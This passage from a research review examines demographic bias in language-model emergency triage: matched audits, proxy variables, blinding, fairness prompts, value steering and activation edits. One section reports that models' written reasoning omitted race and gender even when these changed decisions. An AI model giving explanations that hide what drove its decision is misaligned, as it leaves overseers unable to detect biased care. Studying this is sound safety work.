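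The same phrases had less effect on 245 cases written in the style of the triage handbook, where GPT-OSS-120B's figure fell to 26%. Handbook cases tend to have clearer answers, so a stray phrase matters less. An auditor who used only handbook cases could badly underestimate how much these phrases affect a model's response to real notes.

### Stigma in the record

In those tests, models tended to rate socially disadvantaged patients as more urgent, but details that make a patient sound difficult can lower the rating. UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes an experiment published in *npj Digital Medicine* in October 2026. The researchers paired real emergency department patients from Stanford and Beth Israel Deaconess who had looked about equally ill on arrival, then asked three open models which patient was more likely to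 deteriorate and which should go first. Given only the clinical details, all three picked the higher-risk patient well above chance.

The researchers next added details about age, psychiatric history, drug use and past visits, wording some of them both neutrally and in a stigmatising way. One record might mention an established patient with several chronic conditions, or 17 visits in the past 12 months. Another might describe opioid addiction under treatment, or heroin use that day. Frequent visits and past psychiatric emergencies had some of the strongest effects, making the models more likely to put the sicker patient second, much as staff do when they dismiss someone as a "frequent flyer".

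Asking a model to rank patients has two advantages over asking it to assign each one a level. A ranking reveals a mild preference between two patients who would both be rated level 3 on the five-level scale. And because one of the patients later deteriorated, the researchers could tell which answer was wrong, which most matched tests don't allow.

The phrases within a pair don't always mean the same thing medically, though. Someone who used heroin today faces risks that a patient on stable treatment does not. The researchers also added the details themselves, so the details carried no information about what happened to that patient, and any model that responded to them was bound to do worse. A real count of past visits might help predict deterioration, but this experiment wouldn't show that. It does show that a sentence about a patient's history can outweigh clinical signs that the model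 otherwise used correctly.

An experiment on treatment rather than triage had a similar result. *Artificial Intolerance* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that a single stigmatising sentence in a clinical note moved models toward less aggressive management.

Aljohani and colleagues found mixed results on this point. A psychiatric diagnosis with a past admission made Qwen2.5-7B rate 14% of the children as more urgent and 2% as less urgent, the opposite of the effect in the ranking experiment. Active addiction made the model rate 20% as less urgent and 7% as more urgent. It lowered urgency ratings more than a statement that the patient had no history of drug use, but the difference could be due to chance.

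The difference between the two tasks may explain the conflicting findings on psychiatric history. A nurse assigning a triage level has to consider whether the patient might come to harm while waiting, and a psychiatric history can suggest that risk. When the task is to predict who will deteriorate physically, the same history can suggest a harmless cause for the symptoms. No one has tested this explanation by giving one model both tasks with the same patients. Until someone does, a hospital can't assume that a model that passes an audit of triage levels will also rank waiting patients fairly.

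### Why the racial direction might be reversed

The models that Wang and colleagues tested can't simply be reproducing the triage decisions in hospital records. There are two main candidate explanations, as there are for the reversed pattern in opioid recommendations. Training may make models cautious about disadvantaged groups, and models may have learned to associate race with social or medical risk.

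Caution could explain the difference only if the models applied it to some groups and not others. A generally cautious model would raise the urgency of both versions, and these models more often rated patients as less urgent than the nurse had. Developers might produce selective caution in post-training, the later stage in which they shape how a model responds. Lee and colleagues suggest this explanation but didn't test it.

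Some indirect evidence is consistent with the lean toward Black patients coming from training against discrimination. The lean appears in models from five developers, most of whom train their models to avoid discrimination. It also appears when race is an explicit label, the kind of cue such training would most easily teach models to respond to. Young and Matthews cite an audit by Salinas, Haim and Nyarko in which models gave worse advice to people whose names suggested a racial minority, and the worst advice to people with Black women's names. That audit wasn't about triage, but it raises the possibility that the lean depends on stating race outright. Wang and colleagues used only labels, so their results don't show what would happen if a patient's name were the only clue to race.

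This explanation does not easily account for the sex results, because DeepSeek and Gemini disfavor women most in cases of chest pain. Doctors' neglect of heart disease in women is one of the best-known examples of bias in medicine, so training against discrimination should have addressed it. The training may cover race more thoroughly than sex, or the difference in heart attack risk between men and women may be too prominent in medical text for the training to override.

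Qwen2.5-7B gave the more urgent level to the child who was more disadvantaged in housing or income, which directly supports the risk explanation. Omar and colleagues found something similar in 2024. Their largest differences were in recommendations for mental health assessment, where GPT-4o's score was 73% higher for homeless patients than for patients with no stated identity. A model that links homelessness with danger could plausibly also link being Black with poverty or chronic illness.

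The evidence that this happens for race is limited. Qwen2.5-7B responded to poverty but not to the difference between the race labels, though the test used unusual instructions and patients. The models' explanations add little evidence. When Wang and colleagues had Qwen3 and Mistral give reasons in team discussions, only 12 of 23,021 reasons mentioned a demographic detail. Eight of those, all from Mistral, cited race as a risk factor for disease. None came from a run in which the Black and White versions ended up at different levels.

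Two experiments could separate the explanations. If post-training causes the lean, a model should show it after that stage but not before. Google releases MedGemma-4B in both forms, but Aljohani and colleagues excluded the earlier, inconsistent version from their bias analysis. To test the risk explanation, an auditor could compare complaints for which Black patients have a higher risk of serious illness with complaints for which they don't. A lean from medical associations should be larger for the first set, while a general protective habit should affect both about equally.

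## Training records, hidden cues and the removal of identity

A hospital can train a triage model on its past records so that the recommendations match the levels its nurses usually give. If those levels contained a disparity, the model will tend to learn it. Deleting sex and race from the records stops the model from responding to those words, but other details can carry some of the same information, and a matched test can't detect their influence.

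### The past decision as the target

Training adjusts a model so that it gives a high probability to the level the nurse chose. Over $n$ records, it minimises the loss

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

where $x_i$ is a patient's record and $y_i$ is the nurse's level. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the nurses' own frequencies. Suppose that, for one particular set of notes, nurses put 52% of men and 48% of women at level 2 and the rest at level 3. A model that learns 52% and 48% has a lower loss than one that learns 50% for both. The formula is the same whether the nurses had a good medical reason for the difference or none at all.

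*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known example of a biased target in health care. US health systems used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for a programme of extra help with complex conditions. The algorithm did not use race. Its target was the next year's medical costs, used as a stand-in for illness because sicker patients usually cost more. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. At the score that automatically qualified a patient for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. When the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, the Black share of qualifying patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

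An audit that compared the predicted costs with actual costs would have found little wrong, because at the median score Black patients later cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. A hospital makes the same mistake if it judges a triage model only by its agreement with nurses. The problem is more direct in triage, because the nurse's level is itself the decision that may be biased, whereas cost was a stand-in for illness.

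Obermeyer and colleagues also trained new versions with different targets, still without race as an input. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. A hospital could similarly train a triage model on triage levels assigned by an expert panel, or on the critical treatments that Sax and colleagues used to judge nurses. Neither target avoids the problem, because the panel would work from the nurse's notes and physicians decide who gets treatment.

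### What a model learns from nurses' decisions

Guerra-Adames and colleagues used this weakness by training a model to imitate nurses and then changing the patient's sex in its input. They trained Mistral NeMo, a mid-sized open model, on half of 144,888 adult visits to the Bordeaux hospital between 2016 and 2021. They left out level 1 patients, who often bypass triage. On the other half, the model's weighted kappa with the nurses was 0.72, which is about the level of agreement between nurses.

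The net shift against women was 1.1 points in Bordeaux (range 0.9 to 1.3) and 2.2 points in the Boston data (range 1.7 to 2.7). The Bordeaux shift is 0.011 of a level on average.

Mistral NeMo was trained on a great deal of general text before any triage records, so its lean against women might have come from that text. To check, the researchers trained a smaller model from scratch on the Bordeaux records alone. For moves to a less urgent level, the smaller model's lean against women was 1.0 points, nearly the same as Mistral NeMo's 1.1. For moves to a more urgent level, its lean was 0.4 points and could be zero, compared with 1.0 for Mistral NeMo. Much of the lean therefore probably came from the hospital's records.

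The disparity also varied with the triage nurse, appearing in records from female nurses but falling close to zero in records from male nurses. An earlier study by Guerra-Adames and colleagues had found the same difference. It also found that the disparity was larger when patients reported more pain and smaller when the nurse had more experience. The researchers argue that an accident of the model's training would be unlikely to vary with the nurse in this way. Their argument is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why the records differ.

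They nevertheless call the result evidence about documentation, not about what nurses do at the bedside. The model had only the written record, while the nurse could hear the patient's voice and see their distress. Nurses may also write down different things about men and women, and a matched test keeps that text fixed. Nobody has checked whether the shifted triage levels would have changed a patient's wait or outcome.

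The model may also distort the pattern it learned, because it always gives its most probable answer. If nurses assign level 2 to 52% of similar men and 48% of similar women, and level 3 to the rest, the model assigns level 2 to all of the men and level 3 to all of the women. If the shares at level 2 are 40% and 35%, it assigns level 3 to everyone and the difference disappears. The 1.1-point difference could therefore be larger or smaller than any difference in the nurses' own decisions. The Boston figure is even less direct evidence of those decisions, because its text came from discharge notes, which staff write after triage, and the sections that seemed irrelevant to triage were cut.

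Guerra-Adames and colleagues propose a better test, in which clinicians who don't know the patient's sex triage the original and altered notes again. Until someone runs it, their projection of about 110,000 additional lower-urgency ratings for French women each year deserves little weight, as they stress.

In the last experiment, the researchers deleted the sex field from the Boston records, replaced gendered words with neutral ones and trained the model again. The original model had rated real men 0.033 of a level more urgent than real women on average. After retraining, the difference was 0.0005, plus or minus about 0.013. Agreement with nurses rose slightly, from 0.603 to 0.627.

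This result is more informative than a matched test would be, because it compares different people whose records still differ. However, the researchers trained each version only once, so the small rise in agreement may be due to chance, and they didn't repeat the experiment in Bordeaux. Equal averages are also the right result only if the men and women were equally ill, which would need to be checked against outcomes.

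### Stable answers and unfair labels

Training on nurses' triage levels seemed to have the opposite effect in the audit by Aljohani and colleagues. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 117,247 short cases with levels assigned by nurses at a children's emergency department, plus 245 cases in the style of the triage handbook. After training, added background phrases changed the model's level in 5.27% of tests, down from 16.02%, while the model became more responsive to signs of serious illness.

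The two studies are compatible because they tested different things. Guerra-Adames and colleagues gave their model the patient's sex during training, so it could learn any link between sex and the triage level the nurse assigned. Aljohani and colleagues describe records containing age, complaint, vital signs, examination and medical history, and list no field for race, insurance or housing. A model trained on such records learns to assign levels without those details, so it could become stable even if the nurses had treated some groups unfairly.

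Sickle cell disease shows how a model can repeat an unfair label without relying on a patient's recorded race. In the US, most people with the disease are Black, and the triage handbook puts a severe pain crisis at level 2. Suppose that nurses at one hospital doubted these patients and usually gave them level 3, which is less urgent. A model trained on the records would learn to assign level 3 to a sickle cell crisis. Changing "Black" to "White" in the record would not change the level, so the model would pass a matched test. If 50 of every 1,000 Black patients and 1 of every 1,000 White patients arrived in a crisis, the model would still undertriage Black patients at 50 times the rate of White patients.

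Aljohani and colleagues acknowledge that their trained model may have inherited bias from the nurses' labels. Handbook cases could expose errors like the sickle cell one, because their answers don't come from the hospital's nurses. But the study's outside test used 245 handbook-style cases, the same number as in the training set. If these are the same cases, the trained model's stability on them is weak evidence that it would be stable on new ones.

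### Details that stand in for identity

The sickle cell diagnosis is a proxy, a detail that carries information about a patient's group without naming it. In *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, Zhang (2026) tested 32 possible proxies on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, using 220 visits from a public sample of the Boston data. Each detail had two wordings, one that Zhang expected to make the patient seem less urgent and one expected to make the patient seem more urgent. The model rated each visit with one wording, with the other and with neither.

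For about three-quarters of the details, the average level differed between the two wordings by more than chance would explain. For some others, both wordings moved the level in the same direction, which suggests the model was reacting to the topic, or to any extra sentence, more than to the meaning.

Not all of these shifts are errors. In Zhang's wording, the uninsured patient "reports delaying care due to cost concerns", and the night-shift worker has frequent fatigue. Delayed care and unexplained tiredness can both matter medically, so the three-quarters figure probably overstates how many of the details affected the model without good reason.

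Aljohani and colleagues tested several similar details in 352 children's cases and reported the size of each effect. The table shows the net shift toward a less urgent level, so a negative number means that the phrase moved cases toward a more urgent level on balance.

| Detail added | Original Qwen2.5-7B, points | Trained version, points |
|---|---|---|
| Ambulance crew called ahead | −22.2 | 2.0 |
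| Came by private vehicle | 3.7 | 5.4 |
| Concerns about safety at home | −31.3 | −3.1 |
| Safe home | 14.5 | 2.6 |
| Commercial insurance | 17.0 | 6.8 |
| No insurance | 9.4 | 2.3 |
| Night or weekend surge | −1.1 | 7.7 |
| Weekday daytime | 13.1 | 5.7 |

Training shrank most of the effects, but the effect of a night or weekend surge grew. The trained model lowered urgency more when the department was quiet (by a net 9.7 points) than when it was overcrowded (3.4 points). These results don't support the explanation that the model had learned to rate patients lower when beds are scarce, a habit the Emergency Nurses Association has warned nurses about.

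A proxy produces a disparity when the model responds to it and it is more common in one group. Roughly, the gap it adds is

$$\text{gap} = (p_W - p_B) \times \delta$$

where $p_W$ and $p_B$ are the shares of White and Black patients with the detail, and $\delta$ is its effect on the model. Zhang found that White patients in the Boston records were more likely than Black patients at the same triage level to arrive by ambulance. For the original Qwen model, the difference between the ambulance and private-vehicle phrases was about 26 points. If 35% of White patients and 25% of Black patients came by ambulance (invented shares), White patients would gain about 2.6 points. That is more than Gemini-3-Flash's overall lean against women. A matched test of race would miss it completely, because the way the patient arrived is the same in both versions.

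Ambulance arrival is also evidence of illness, and the White patients at this hospital tend to be older, which may be why more of them come by ambulance. Deleting the detail would remove that evidence along with the disparity. An auditor needs to look beyond the model and check whether patients who arrive by ambulance turn out to be sicker than others with the same complaint and vital signs, and whether this is equally true in each group.

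Free text contains many weaker proxies, and deleting them all is probably impossible. In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) removed every explicit mention of race from nurses' notes at the Boston hospital and at Columbia University Medical Center in New York, then trained models to predict whether each patient was Black or White. Given one Black and one White patient, the best model identified which was which 83% of the time in Boston and 78% in New York. Some of the clues were illnesses, such as sickle cell disease and asthma. Others came from what nurses chose to write. Among married women, for example, the notes mentioned a husband for 64% of White patients and 50% of Black patients. Deleting the 25 most predictive words for each race lowered the Boston figure only to 73%.

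Adam and colleagues tested whether this matters for treatment by attaching an invented, biased decision, such as whether to give a painkiller, to real notes with race removed. When eligible White patients in the invented decisions got the treatment 30 percentage points more often than eligible Black patients, a model trained on those decisions recommended it nearly 10 points more often for White patients. With a 10-point bias in the training data, the gap in recommendations was 3 points. Removing race cut the disparity by about two-thirds.

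A triage record would probably reveal less about a patient's race. These models had all the nursing notes from a hospital stay, about 24 per patient in Boston, while a triage entry may be a few lines long. Adam and colleagues also asked 42 physicians to guess race from ten of the notes. The physicians were right 54% of the time, and the researchers conclude that people supervising a model wouldn't notice if it was inferring race. But they had picked four notes the model got right, four it got wrong and two it was unsure about, so the model did little better than the physicians on the same ten.

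The simulation also makes it harder to interpret the retraining result for sex. If a third of the original 0.033 gap had remained in the neutral text, the model would still have rated men 0.011 of a level more urgent than women. That is within the range Guerra-Adames and colleagues report. Their experiment shows that most of the gap depended on explicit markers of sex, but it can't rule out a leak of the size Adam and colleagues found for race.

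### Blinding as a remedy

Blinding removes demographic details from a case before the model processes it, usually without retraining the model. This makes the two versions of a matched pair identical, so the model automatically passes the paired test. It would pass even if it undertriaged every real woman whose medication or medical history revealed her sex.

This affects how to read the blinding results in *EQUITRIAGE*. Young and Matthews report that blinding lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's directional ratio from 2.15 to 1.00, which they count as a success. The table gives the ratios beside each model's agreement with nurses.

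| Model | Ratio, plain | Ratio, blinded | Weighted kappa, plain | Weighted kappa, blinded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 1.34 | 1.22 | 0.598 | 0.584 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 1.11 | 0.99 | 0.458 | 0.417 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2.15 | 1.00 | 0.535 | 0.446 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.496 | 0.456 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.436 | 0.208 |

The estimate of Gemini's blinded ratio is worse than DeepSeek's, but it comes from fewer than 50 flips, and the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.71 to 2.20. Neither ratio measures how the blinded model treats real women. Blinding does guarantee that the model can't respond to the word "female", which is useful for DeepSeek because that word alone skewed its recommendations. The medications, complaints and history that remain might still skew them.

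Young and Matthews also tested a version without the name and sex but with the age. DeepSeek's ratio was then 1.25, and they conclude that age, alone or together with the clinical details, accounts for the rest of its bias against women. That can't be true for matched pairs, because both versions of a pair have the same age and are identical after blinding. The 1.25 instead compares the model's answer for each blinded case with its answer for the original case, which still named the patient and stated their sex.

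The most natural reading of a ratio above 1 here is that removing the labels tended to raise women's urgency ratings or lower men's. That would be a sign that blinding had undone some of the original bias. The size of the shift is roughly consistent with this. A ratio of 1.25 with a flip rate of 12.9% is a net shift of 1.4 points, while changing the gender word alone moved DeepSeek by 2.4 points, so a patient with no stated sex would fall between the man and the woman. Gemini's ratio of 0.95 in the same test is harder to interpret because the change of provider may have affected it.

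The harm from blinding is easier to see in the kappa columns, which measure agreement with the nurses. Young and Matthews had decided that a remedy should not lower kappa by more than 0.05. Blinding lowered it by only 0.014 for Gemini, but by 0.089 for DeepSeek and by more than half for Nemotron. Some of this loss presumably comes from removing age, since Guerra-Adames and colleagues removed only sex and saw no loss. But they also retrained their model on neutral text, whereas these models were given incomplete records of a kind they had not been trained on. Young and Matthews don't report kappa for the version that kept age, so the effect of removing age can't be separated from the effect of not retraining.

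A model that isn't given the patient's age has to treat chest pain at 25 and at 75 alike, so it will tend to undertriage the older patient. Hiding age could also make a racial gap look smaller. In the seven-hospital study of triage levels, White patients were much older than Black patients. If hiding age led the model to rate older patients as less urgent, the two groups' average levels would move closer together, but nobody's care would be fairer and some older patients would wait longer than they should.

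A proper test of blinding would use each real record once, hiding the patient's actual sex and race from the model but not from the auditor. Among patients who later needed critical treatment, the auditor would count how many in each group the model placed at level 3 or below, with and without blinding. Among the other patients, the auditor would count how many the model moved up to level 2. Blinding would have worked if the gaps between groups shrank and no group had more missed emergencies than before. Young and Matthews already have the blinded answers and have linked their cases to hospital admission, but they published the comparison with admission only for the plain instruction. They could run a first version of this test without querying the models again, though admission is a weak measure because it depends on physicians' judgment.

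For now, removing name and race but keeping age looks safer than removing everything. Whether to remove sex is harder to decide, because removing it from every case would also remove it where it matters medically, as with a possible ectopic pregnancy.

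## Steering a model toward fairness

Unlike blinding, value steering leaves demographic details in the case and pushes the model's decisions toward a stated value, such as fairness. A hospital can do this by retraining the model, giving it instructions, or editing its internal activity. Instructions are easy to add and work with any model, but in triage the same wording helped one model and gave another a new bias. Internal edits worked better than instructions in tests on hiring, but they require access to the model's internals, and the results on clinical notes are weaker.

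### Telling the model to be fair

Young and Matthews added a fairness instruction to their plain triage prompt, telling the model to decide only on "clinical severity indicators" and not to let demographics influence its judgment. The name, age and sex stayed in the case. Each cell below gives the result with the plain prompt, then with the fairness prompt. The net shifts are calculated from the flip rates and ratios, and a negative number means men got the less urgent level more often.

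| Model | Flip rate | Directional ratio | Net shift against women, points | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% → 11.7% | 1.34 → 1.10 | 1.7 → 0.6 | 0.598 → 0.601 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% → 38.1% | 1.11 → 0.80 | 0.5 → −4.2 | 0.458 → 0.417 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% → 11.3% | 2.15 → 2.12 | 4.4 → 4.1 | 0.535 → 0.510 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% → 34.3% | 0.92 → 1.05 | −0.5 → 0.8 | 0.496 → 0.431 |
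| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% → 48.9% | 0.92 → 0.96 | −1.8 → −1.0 | 0.436 → 0.372 |

Gemini-3-Flash had the best result. Its demographic parity difference fell from 2.1 points to 0.6, which is small enough to be chance, and its agreement with nurses didn't fall. The instruction made changes in triage level more even between women and men, but the flip rate stayed at 11.7%, far above the model's noise floor of about 0.5%. The name and sex therefore still changed the triage level in roughly one pair in nine.

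DeepSeek-V3.1 had the largest lean to correct, and the instruction barely affected it.

The fairness prompt made GPT-4.1-Nano worse. Its flips showed no clear lean under the plain prompt, but with the fairness prompt about 1,980 went against men and 1,580 against women, a gap too large to be due to chance. This new lean against men is about as large as DeepSeek's lean against women. The usual checks would not have detected it, because the parity difference rose only to 2.8 points, below the 5-point limit, and kappa fell by 0.041, less than the 0.05 that Young and Matthews allowed.

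They suggest that the instruction raised flip rates in GPT-4.1-Nano and Mistral-Small-3.2 by drawing attention to demographics. It may instead have made the two models less stable overall. The blinded cases show how often the models change their answers to identical text, but only under the plain prompt, so the noise under the fairness prompt is unknown. Mistral's flips were nearly balanced in direction, which is consistent with noise. Noise could also explain many of GPT-4.1-Nano's extra flips, but not their direction.

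Ahsan and Wallace saw a similar overcorrection. When they told two small Gemma 2 models not to make assumptions based on the patient's race, the difference between Black and White versions shrank in four of five clinical tests. In the fifth, which asked whether a patient was at risk of cocaine abuse, the model leaned toward "Yes" for Black patients without the instruction and for White patients with it.

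Instructions can also reduce accuracy. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, whether hospital discharge summaries supported each of 16 diagnoses. Telling it to rely only on clinical findings corrected 12.9% of its wrong answers but made 2.8% of its right answers wrong. Because the model had far more right answers than wrong ones to begin with, the published rates imply that the instruction fixed about 290 answers and broke about 410.

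A long list of details to ignore can include some that matter. Aljohani and colleagues told their models to ignore 16 kinds of detail, including recent hospital stays and safety at home, which they accept can sometimes matter for triage. When the original Qwen model rated a child as more urgent because of concerns about safety at home, it broke the instruction but may have been right. The researchers also didn't test the models without the list, so the study can't show how much it helped.

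An anti-bias instruction that works in a simple test may fail in a realistic one. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked models whether to interview job applicants whose applications differed only in signals of race or gender. Every request included one of four anti-bias instructions. In a simple version of the task, four open models treated Black and White applicants almost equally. The researchers then added a company's name, location and description of its culture. With the same instructions, Mistral Small 24B's gap in interview rates grew from 2 points to 11, in favour of Black applicants. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

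Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black and female applicants. The researchers suspected that the diversity language in Meta's description of its culture caused this, but removing that language made little difference.

A hospital's real instructions would contain context such as local rules or the number of free beds. An auditor who tests a fairness instruction with a short generic prompt could therefore approve an instruction that fails in practice.

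Young and Matthews also describe a method that doesn't depend on the model following an instruction. The hospital runs each case twice, once with the patient described as a man and once as a woman, and combines the two answers. They propose taking the most common answer, but when the two answers differ, neither is more common, so the hospital needs a rule for ties. Always taking the more urgent level would guarantee that the patient's sex made no difference. With DeepSeek, it would also raise the urgency level for women in about 8% of cases and for men in about 4%, and those patients would compete for the same beds.

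### Asking the model to reason first

Step-by-step reasoning raised flip rates in four of the five models, though Young and Matthews had predicted it would lower them. This was in addition to the loss of agreement with nurses described earlier. DeepSeek's flip rate rose from 12.0% to 57.5%. Its flips became less lopsided, with the directional ratio falling from 2.15 to 1.35, but there were so many more of them that the net shift against women nearly doubled, from 4.4 to 8.6 points.

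Gemini-3-Flash was the exception on flip rates. It put 93% of patients at level 1, so its near-perfect fairness scores (a ratio of 1.00 and a parity difference of 0.2 points) are weak evidence of fairness.

Young and Matthews contrast their result with earlier work in which this kind of prompt reduced gender bias on general reasoning tasks. A prompt that followed the ESI's questions more closely might do better than theirs.

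The evidence so far suggests that a supervisor can't rely on a model's written reasons to catch a biased decision. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's race or gender, and none of the written reasoning acknowledged either one. In hiring tests with three other models, keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o also found no mention of race or gender, even where interview rates clearly differed. A nurse reading a triage model's explanation would probably be no more likely to notice bias.

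### Steering toward a named value

A fairness instruction specifies what the model should ignore. Researchers have also tried giving models a value to act on, much as one medic might prioritize following rules and another saving the most lives. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Medical Triage Alignment dataset to test this approach. Cognitive scientists wrote its 62 scenarios, each offering choices that reflect a high or low level of one of six attributes.

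| Attribute | Scenarios | What a person high in it does |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 21 | Tries to save the most people, even if some go without care |
| Moral desert | 12 | Favours patients who behaved well, such as someone hurt while helping others |
| Continuing care | 12 | Stays with the current patient instead of switching to a new one |
| Risk aversion | 8 | Prefers a predictable outcome, even if the average result is somewhat worse |
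| Fairness | 6 | Values nobody more because of their group, identity or past actions |
| Protocol focus | 3 | Follows the rules even when that wastes time or effort |

Fairness here means impartiality among casualties. An unfair medic first treats a friend, a member of the medic's own group, or someone of high status. This involves choosing between different people, not comparing matched versions of one patient.

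To steer a model, Hu and colleagues put a definition of the attribute in the prompt and described how a person high or low in it behaves. They then sampled ten answers, five with the high version of the prompt and five with the low version, and scored each choice $c$ by a weighted vote. For a high target, the score is

$$\text{score}(c) = n_{\text{high}}(c) - n_{\text{low}}(c)$$

where each $n$ counts how often the model picked $c$ under that prompt. Suppose a medic must choose between a friend and a stranger with worse injuries. Under the high-fairness prompt the model picks the friend three times and the stranger twice, and under the low-fairness prompt it picks the friend all five times. The friend scores 3 − 5 = −2 and the stranger scores 2 − 0 = 2, so the vote selects the stranger. The model had mostly picked the friend even when told to be fair, but the subtraction cancels a preference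 that is present under both prompts.

The method worked well for some models but hardly improved Falcon 7B. Averaged over the six attributes, Llama 2 13B made the intended choice about half the time without steering. With the prompt and the vote, it did so 83% of the time for high targets and 86% for low ones. Because steering also worked for low targets, whoever writes the prompt could make a model biased about as easily as they could make it fair.

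Later systems used the same scenarios, including *ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025), software for comparing steering methods. One of its examples shows that steering toward a value can override clinical urgency. A car has hit a thief and a bystander who tried to stop the thief. Without steering, a Mistral model chose to treat the thief, whose injuries were more serious, but it chose the bystander when steered toward moral desert.

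The four prompted models scored between 58% and 83% on the fairness scenarios, or seven to ten correct answers out of twelve (six scenarios, each tested with a high and a low target). Kaleido-XXL, a model trained to judge which values are relevant to a choice, had the best average over all six attributes (83%) but scored 50% on fairness, which a model could also score by ignoring the target and giving the same answer both times.

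Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DecisionFlow*, expanded the dataset to 200 cases and split the decision into steps. The model lists the factors in the case, such as injury severity and social identity, and rates how relevant each factor $j$ is to each possible action $i$. It then gives each factor a weight that depends on the target value. Factors with weights below a cut-off $\epsilon$ drop out, and the action with the highest total wins:

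$$\text{score}(i) = \sum_j w'_{ij}\, r_{ij} \qquad w'_{ij} = \begin{cases} w_{ij} & \text{if } |w_{ij}| > \epsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $r_{ij}$ is the rating and $w_{ij}$ the weight. With this method, GPT-4o matched 90.5% of high targets and 68.0% of low targets across all attributes, compared with 88.0% and 22.0% when it answered directly. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on high targets fell from 87% to 76%.

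An auditor can inspect the factors and weights. But the same model supplies the ratings, so identity could affect the result even when "social identity" is no longer in the table. If the model rated a man's chest pain as more severe than a woman's, the bias would enter through the injury severity rating. Chen and colleagues also say that a medic who puts fairness first should disregard age and consider only severity, which may suit a battlefield but not an emergency department.

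No one appears to have tested any of these steered models on matched cases that differ only in the patient's demographics. The published scores measure how often a model picks the option that a scenario's author labelled as fair, and Hu and colleagues designed the labels to be obvious to people. A model could pick the obviously fair option every time and still rate a Black patient and a White patient differently in an ordinary case of abdominal pain. Running the matched cases from an existing triage audit through a model steered toward high fairness would test for this with little effort.

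### An index of how well steering works

Kohane (2024), in *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proposes a single score for any method of steering, the Alignment Compliance Index:

$$\text{ACI} = (C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}}) + \lambda\,(P_{\text{after}} - P_{\text{before}})$$

$C$ is the model's average agreement with a chosen standard, $P$ is its average agreement with itself across repeated runs, and $\lambda$ is the weight given to consistency. Kohane measured both kinds of agreement with kappa and set $\lambda$ to 1, so the index can range from −4 to 4.

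Each model had to decide which of two patients should get the next day's free clinic appointment. The models judged 200 pairs of invented patients three times each, and their decisions were compared with those of one physician, Kohane. Kohane tried to steer the models by showing them 100 further choices as examples. In a separate test, the models were told to pick whoever stood to gain more quality-adjusted life years, a measure that combines length and quality of life.

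| Steering method and model | Agreement with the physician | Agreement between runs | ACI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples, GPT-4o | 0.17 → 0.26 | −0.14 → 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Examples, Gemini Advanced | 0.23 → 0.14 | 0.26 → 0.01 | −0.34 |
| Examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.17 → 0.05 | 0.09 → −0.16 | −0.37 |
| Life-years instruction, GPT-4o | 0.17 → 0.09 | −0.14 → 1.00 | 1.07 |

GPT-4o got the highest score in the study even though its agreement with the physician had nearly halved, because its answers had become perfectly consistent. The two parts of the index therefore need separate reporting. If a hospital used the index with fairness as the target, a model could score well by giving the same unfair answer every time. The lower agreement doesn't mean that GPT-4o failed to follow the instruction, since the physician's choices weren't meant to maximise life-years, which a day's delay would rarely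 affect.

Naming a value also doesn't determine how a model will apply it. In one pair, a 43-year-old had breast cancer and a 71-year-old had Alzheimer's disease. When Kohane asked afterwards for the principle behind each decision, all three models cited favouring the worst-off. But GPT-4o and Claude had chosen the patient with cancer, citing the disease, while Gemini had chosen the older patient, citing age. These explanations may not reflect what produced the decisions.

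One physician's preferences are a narrow standard. In *The Human Values Project*, Kohane (2025) calls for an international effort to collect triage decisions from a wide range of professionals and lay people.

### Finding a direction and neutralising it

As a model processes text, each of its layers represents every word or word fragment as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Researchers have found that many concepts correspond to directions in the space of these numbers. To find a direction for race, they run texts about Black people and texts about White people through the model, average the activations for each group, and subtract one average from the other:

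$$u = \frac{\bar h_{B} - \bar h_{W}}{\lVert \bar h_{B} - \bar h_{W} \rVert}$$

The product $h \cdot u$ then measures how far a particular activation $h$ points along that direction. There are three common ways to use it:

$$\text{add: } h' = h + \alpha u \qquad \text{remove: } h' = h - (h \cdot u)\,u \qquad \text{set to midpoint: } h' = h - (h \cdot u - b)\,u$$

Adding the direction pushes the model toward one group, with strength $\alpha$. Removing it sets the reading along $u$ to zero. The third edit sets the reading to $b$, halfway between the two groups' averages. If texts about Black people average 6 along the direction and texts about White people average 4, this edit sets every reading to 5, so later layers can't use that direction to distinguish the groups. Removal would set every reading to 0, well outside the range the model normally handles.

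Karvonen and Marks applied the midpoint edit to race and gender together, at every layer and every position in the text. They also rescaled the direction by how much each number normally varies, which reduced the damage to some models. In early trials, simply removing the direction left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

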